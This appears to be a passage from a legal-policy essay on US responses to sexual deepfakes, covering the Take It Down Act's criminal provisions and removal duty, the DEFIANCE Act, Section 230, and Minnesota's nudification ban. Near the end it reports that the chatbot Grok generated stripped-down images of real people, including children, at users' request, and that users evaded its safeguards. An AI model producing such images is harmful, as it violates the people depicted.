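The two sides have moved closer since 2019. Matthew Kugler told The Politic that even the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was "somewhat willing to concede" that pornographic deepfakes had to be stopped. Franks told DiResta and colleagues in 2025 that officials might use the Take It Down Act's removal requirement for political ends. This is very close to the civil libertarian argument she once called a delusion.

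### Three federal approaches

Congress has considered several versions of the law Franks wants. In 2024 she preferred HR 3106, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which CCRI had worked on with the bill's sponsor, Representative Joe Morelle. It would have created both a crime and a right to sue, but Congress never passed it.

| | HR 3106 | DEFIANCE Act | Take It Down Act (forgeries of adults) |
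|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Disclosing or threatening to disclose | Making, sharing, requesting and receiving, or holding with intent to share | Publishing or threatening to publish online |
| State of mind or harm | Recklessness about harm, or intent to harass, annoy, threaten, alarm or cause substantial harm | Knowledge or recklessness about the lack of consent | For publication, intent to harm or actual harm |
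| Remedy | Criminal penalties and lawsuits | Lawsuits only | Criminal penalties only |
| Status | Not enacted | Passed the Senate, stalled in the House | In force since May 2025 |

HR 3106 would have required prosecutors to prove recklessness about harm or a hostile purpose, which is more than Franks's minimum. But an intent to "annoy" counted as a hostile purpose. That is a weak requirement for a crime that punishes speech, and a defendant would surely have challenged it.

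The DEFIANCE Act covers more conduct and gives victims more control, since they need not wait for a prosecutor. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a guide to where members of Congress stand, damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 when the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym. The bill covers forgeries that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic images, even if they are labeled, so it makes the same compromise as Franks. In 2024 she complained that the bill contained no crime, but the Take It Down Act has since created one.

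Kennedy Aikey, writing in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, points out that a victim has to know whom to sue, and a subpoena may lead only to a foreign address or a public Wi-Fi network. An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate in 2024 and died in the House. The Senate passed the current version on 13 January 2026, but it was still stalled in the House on 17 November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to lobby for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports the bill because the bill's specific wording protects lawful speech, and warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it breaks in December.

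### The crime Congress enacted

Under the Take It Down Act, someone who publishes a digital forgery of an adult faces up to two years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent, and either intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The image must also not be a matter of public concern or show something that the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. That last condition makes more sense for real photographs, because a person cannot have exposed a body that an app generated. The statute's definition of a forgery includes a realism test like the one in the DEFIANCE Act.

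For images of minors, the maximum is three years, and the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if it depicts an adult and 30 months if it depicts a minor.

The boy with the phone would probably not be guilty under the Act, because he showed his friends a screen and posted nothing. Even sending them the file might not be a crime, because the Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could decide that a private message to one person does not count as publishing.

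In 2025, Franks called the criminal provisions "pretty good" and better than most state laws. They are easier to defend under *Alvarez* than the minimum she proposes, because they require proof of harm or of intent to cause it. Her main objection is to the Act's exception for a person who publishes an intimate image or forgery of "himself or herself engaged in nudity or sexually explicit conduct".

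Congress presumably wanted to protect people who post their own nude selfies, but the exception does not require the publisher to be the only person in the picture. Franks gives the example of a man who edits himself into a fabricated sexual image of a woman. He can argue that the forgery depicts him, and a man who secretly films himself having sex with someone can make the same argument about the recording. A judge could read the exception more narrowly, because Congress cannot have meant to reward the man for adding himself to the abuse. However, judges often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Franks says the sponsors repeatedly promised her a correction and never made it, "which makes me think it wasn't a mistake". She may be right, but the sponsors may also have been reluctant to reopen a bill that was about to pass.

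The first conviction under the Act did not test the exception. James Strahler, a 38-year-old man from Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). He had sent one woman AI-generated pictures of her having sex with male relatives and posted hundreds of images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in September. Given the Act's short maximum terms, the other crimes probably account for most of that sentence. Still, the Act gave prosecutors a way to charge him for the forgeries, since Ohio has no state law on sexual deepfakes.

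Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a July study by the newsletter Court Watch, which described three successful prosecutions over manipulated images, all of defendants who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would be as effective against an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a fake of one person. Federal authorities have also pursued distributors. In June they seized websites that published forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). If Franks is right that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, a few long sentences for serial offenders will do little to deter the ordinary user of a nudify app.

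## What platforms and makers of AI tools should answer for

Someone who finds a fake nude of herself online usually wants it removed long before a court could punish anyone, and the platform can do that faster than a prosecutor can. The Take It Down Act therefore also requires platforms to remove such images, a duty that took effect in May 2026. Franks broadly supports the Act's criminal provision but opposed the removal duty.

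### How the removal duty works

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, and to services that publish intimate images without consent as a regular part of their business. Congress left out email, broadband providers and sites that mostly offer content they select themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Suppose one of the boy's friends photographs his phone screen and posts the nudified picture of their classmate on a social network. The girl, or someone she authorises, can report it to the platform. The notice must be in writing, with a signature and contact details. It must include enough information for the platform to find the picture and a brief statement of her good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces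 the duty, explains in its guidance for businesses that she does not need an account with the platform.

The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", which the girl does not have to report one by one. The law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. If a classmate crops the picture before reposting it, the copy may also no longer count as "identical", and the platform would then not have to look for it.

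The FTC suggests, but does not require, that platforms use hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it if somebody uploads it again. Platforms can share these fingerprints through StopNCII.org. But if the image appears on a site that does not use the service, the victim has to send a new notice.

A platform that ignores a valid request risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The Act protects a platform from claims over removing a lawful picture in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the picture no right to challenge the decision.

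### Why Franks called it a "poison pill"

Franks told DiResta and colleagues in 2025 that the removal duty was a "poison pill" because Congress had attached it to a criminal ban she wanted. She thought the duty was unconstitutional and would also hurt victims. A CCRI statement quoted by Gizmodo had called the provision "highly susceptible to misuse".

Her most technical complaint is that the removal duty covers both too much and too little. The Act's criminal part treats authentic images, which it calls "intimate visual depictions", separately from "digital forgeries". The removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions, a term Congress borrowed from a 2022 law that lets victims sue over leaked images. Franks said the older law refers to authentic images, so a bill promoted as a remedy for deepfakes might not require platforms to remove them.

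The enacted text gives her some support, because courts usually assume that Congress means different things by different terms, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But the Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction created or altered by technological means, which makes forgeries one type of intimate visual depiction. Congress also put the word "authentic" in the titles of the offences about real images, which it would hardly have needed to do if "intimate visual depiction" already excluded fakes. The FTC tells businesses that the duty covers digital forgeries. A court could disagree with the agency, but Franks's reading is the weaker one, and a platform that relied on it would risk penalties.

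Her argument that the removal duty covers too much is stronger. The criminal provision excludes matters of public concern and what an adult voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, but the removal duty does not. Techdirt's *Take It Down Act Has Best Of Intentions, Worst Of Mechanisms* includes the same criticism. A newspaper could lawfully post a photograph of a naked protester, and the protester could demand its removal under a provision meant for victims of abuse. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the duty might extend to "potentially any images involving intimate or sexual content".

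Franks also objected that the Take It Down Act does little to discourage false reports. Under the copyright takedown system, people who demand removal must make part of their statement under penalty of perjury and can be liable if they knowingly misrepresent their case. The Act requires only a statement of good faith. She predicted a "torrent" of bad-faith complaints that would keep platforms from getting to the real ones.

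Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a different danger in the same discussion. A single post earns a platform very little, so a company facing a 48-hour deadline and a possible penalty may delete whatever anyone reports. Genuine victims would then get quick removals, but other people would lose lawful pictures. This and the torrent Franks described could both happen, but probably not on the same platform, since a company that deletes everything reported would have no queue of reports to review.

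A frightened teenager with a valid claim might not sign a request that carries a perjury warning. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that concern for victims may also be why Congress left out an appeal for the person who posted the image. That concern is a good reason to keep an image down while an appeal is pending, but not to deny any appeal to a photographer whose lawful work a stranger has reported.

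### Political enforcement and false hope

Franks doubted that the FTC would enforce the duty fairly. President Trump had moved to fire its Democratic commissioners, and she thought the agency might pursue companies he disliked and leave his allies alone. She asked whether X, owned by Elon Musk, had any reason to fear an investigation while Musk was close to the president. She also found it odd that Congress had given the FTC power over nonprofits for this purpose, because she could not think of a nonprofit among the worst distributors of intimate images.

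Some of this was speculation in 2025, although the EFF reported that Trump had said he would use the law to censor his critics. In June 2026 the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment, according to Techdirt. The lawsuit did not involve the Take It Down Act, so it is not evidence that the FTC has abused the removal duty, but it does make Franks's concern about nonprofits harder to dismiss.

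Her last objection was that the duty gives victims false hope. "This isn't a process that we know how to make work yet," she said, and she expected victims to discover that the law had not solved their problem. Even if every platform complies, the girl in the example must still find the picture, report it and watch for altered copies. But a remedy that works only some of the time can still be worth having, as long as nobody tells the girl it will do more.

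### The case for a deadline

Other victims' organisations supported the duty because they had seen survivors struggle to get images removed without one. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, by the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), describes survivors going through a long and often fruitless process on one platform after another, while the images can threaten their jobs, housing and safety. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2024) likewise called getting images removed an "uphill battle". RAINN also backed the bill, in endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

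NNEDV names CCRI among the groups that had long wanted swift and reliable removal, so the disagreement is about how to achieve it. Franks would drop the provision, which would leave victims relying on the platforms' own rules. According to Franks, CCRI successfully lobbied every major platform to adopt a policy against such images. But Branum, who shared most of her objections, said that platforms do not always respond in time and often do not explain what they will remove.

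Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress also told DiResta and colleagues that some victims don't want to go to court: "Sometimes they just want it down." He expected the duty to help most on smaller sites, because a company like Facebook already bans these images. Franks agrees that smaller platforms are often the worst offenders, which is a reason to repair the duty rather than abolish it. Congress could add the exclusion for matters of public concern and a penalty for deliberate lies without giving platforms more than 48 hours.

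### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC wrote to at least 15 leading technology companies on 11 May to remind them of the deadline, according to Orrick. On 19 May, when the duty took effect, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply. The next day it announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools.

Those letters went to the kind of business Franks had feared the agency would overlook. FTC staff wrote in the template that they had "reason to believe" each recipient was a covered platform that had failed to comply. That may be right for a site that displays users' pictures in a public gallery, but it is less obvious for an app that returns the picture only to the person who asked for it. In any case, a removal process is an odd remedy for a nudify app, because a girl can't report a picture she doesn't know about, and the boy who made it can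 make another in seconds.

NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* also counts the seizure of websites that published forged nudes as a sign that the Act is working, but those seizures fall under the Act's criminal part, not the removal duty. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

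The FTC's warning letters show that it is paying attention, but not whether victims are getting pictures removed or how much lawful material is being removed too. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day the duty took effect, asked companies to include removal requests in their transparency reports. Figures on how many requests companies received, granted and rejected would help test both Franks's prediction and the hopes of the duty's supporters.

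### Section 230 and the alternative Franks prefers

Franks told DiResta and colleagues that she would rather see "real Section 230 reform" than rules about how many hours a platform has to act. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a fake nude on a social network, the woman depicted can try to sue the user, but courts will usually dismiss a claim against the network. Franks thinks this gives companies too little reason to prevent abuse.

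Section 230 does not shield platforms from federal crimes such as the one in the Take It Down Act, which is partly why Franks wanted a federal crime. But prosecutors would have to prove that the platform "knowingly" published the image. That usually means showing that it actually knew what the image was, although courts sometimes accept deliberate ignorance. The Act also has its own defence for services that only provide access to a network someone else controls. The Congressional Research Service thinks this defence is probably narrower than Section 230, but few courts have interpreted it. Only the government can bring criminal charges, so the exception for federal crimes does not help a victim who wants to sue.

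Section 230 may protect platforms even from the removal duty, because Congress did not say how the two laws fit together. A platform could argue that Section 230 protects it from an FTC penalty, and the FTC could reply that Congress must have meant the newer duty to be enforceable. The FTC's argument seems better to the extent that the platform's defence would leave the duty with almost no effect, but a court would have to decide.

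Neither Franks's 2024 statement nor the 2025 discussion sets out the wording of the reform she wants. The statement calls for reform "to reward tech industry recklessness", an obvious slip for the opposite. The wording matters because civil liability can lead to the same over-removal that she criticises in the 48-hour rule. A platform that fears a lawsuit over every reported nude has a reason to delete images before checking the reports. A reform limited to companies that knew about abuse and did nothing would reduce that risk, but victims would have more to prove.

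### Grok as maker and publisher

Section 230 was written for companies that carry other people's material. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, also produces its own. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked it to alter photographs of other people, including children, and it generated images of them in bikinis or otherwise stripped down, according to Techdirt.

Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. He asked Grok to put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result. As criticism grew, he said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences".

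Accounts of the scale are hard to compare. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, put the number of nudified images Grok posted in the "millions" but did not explain how it reached that figure. Minnesota has referred in court to a "staggering amount" of CSAM from products like Grok's image generator, but this is a litigant's description, not a count. Any total also depends on the definition, since counting every unwanted bikini picture gives a much larger number than counting only nudity. Neither number would show how many different people were targeted.

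The Take It Down Act's criminal provision covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so a fake of a woman in a bikini probably falls outside it, however humiliating she finds it. In January 2026, platforms' duty to remove images under the Act was still four months from taking effect. Victims could try to sue under a 2022 federal law, but courts had not settled whether it applies to altered images. Franks had good reason to call American law on these images "pretty murky" that month.

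Franks is more definite about Section 230. She argues that a company whose model generates an image helps to create it, and so cannot claim the protection meant for companies that carry other people's content. The statute supports her, because it treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing material as a provider of that material. When a user uploads a photograph of a clothed person and asks for a nude, the model generates the naked body.

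Nudify apps and Grok make the sexual image when a customer asks for it, so the customer doesn't have to paint the body by hand. This weakens a defense companies could raise, that they only provide a tool and should no more be blamed for its use than the maker of a photo editor. The comparison is weaker still when the system also posts the result publicly, as Grok did on X.

But Franks's argument would not help a woman sue X over a fake that her harasser made with another company's app and then posted on X, because X would not have helped create the image. Even a company without immunity is liable only if it has broken some other law, so a plaintiff suing over a bikini picture would still have to identify a law the company broke.

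Several people have sued xAI over the images, according to Techdirt, and police have arrested users for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. xAI has also begun suing users it says evaded its safeguards. It is fair to blame users, since they chose the victims, but their guilt does not settle what xAI owed those victims, just as the boy's guilt would not settle whether somebody should have sold him the app.

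### Minnesota's ban on the tools

A law against sharing sexual deepfakes does not cover a nudify app whose user keeps the picture private. Minnesota therefore made the provider responsible. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of identifiable people that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

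In the boy's case, the app's operator would break this law as soon as the app produced the picture, even if the boy never showed it to anyone and the girl never found out. The law might still not apply to the bikini pictures from January, since a bikini covers the body parts that such laws usually list.

Minnesota's legislature passed its ban on AI nudification with one vote against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI sued three days before the ban took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Minnesota answered that the law was narrowly tailored to nonconsensual sexual imagery, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports.

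xAI's complaint about breadth deserves an answer. On the description that Reuters gives, the ban depends on what the picture shows, and an adult who altered a photograph of herself could trigger it. The size of the penalty matters too. No maker of a general image generator can guarantee that every user will fail to get round its safeguards, and xAI told the court it would suspend features in Minnesota for fear of fines. Such a threat is most effective against a large company with assets to lose. An anonymous nudify site abroad may ignore it.

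On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued, largely because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him as writing that the technology's harm was "undisputed". He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, which he said raised "complex" questions.

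Four weeks after that victory for the state, on 2 October, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. In its appeal, xAI disputed that it had delayed and said its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges doubted the law itself or only wanted to avoid fines before hearing the case.
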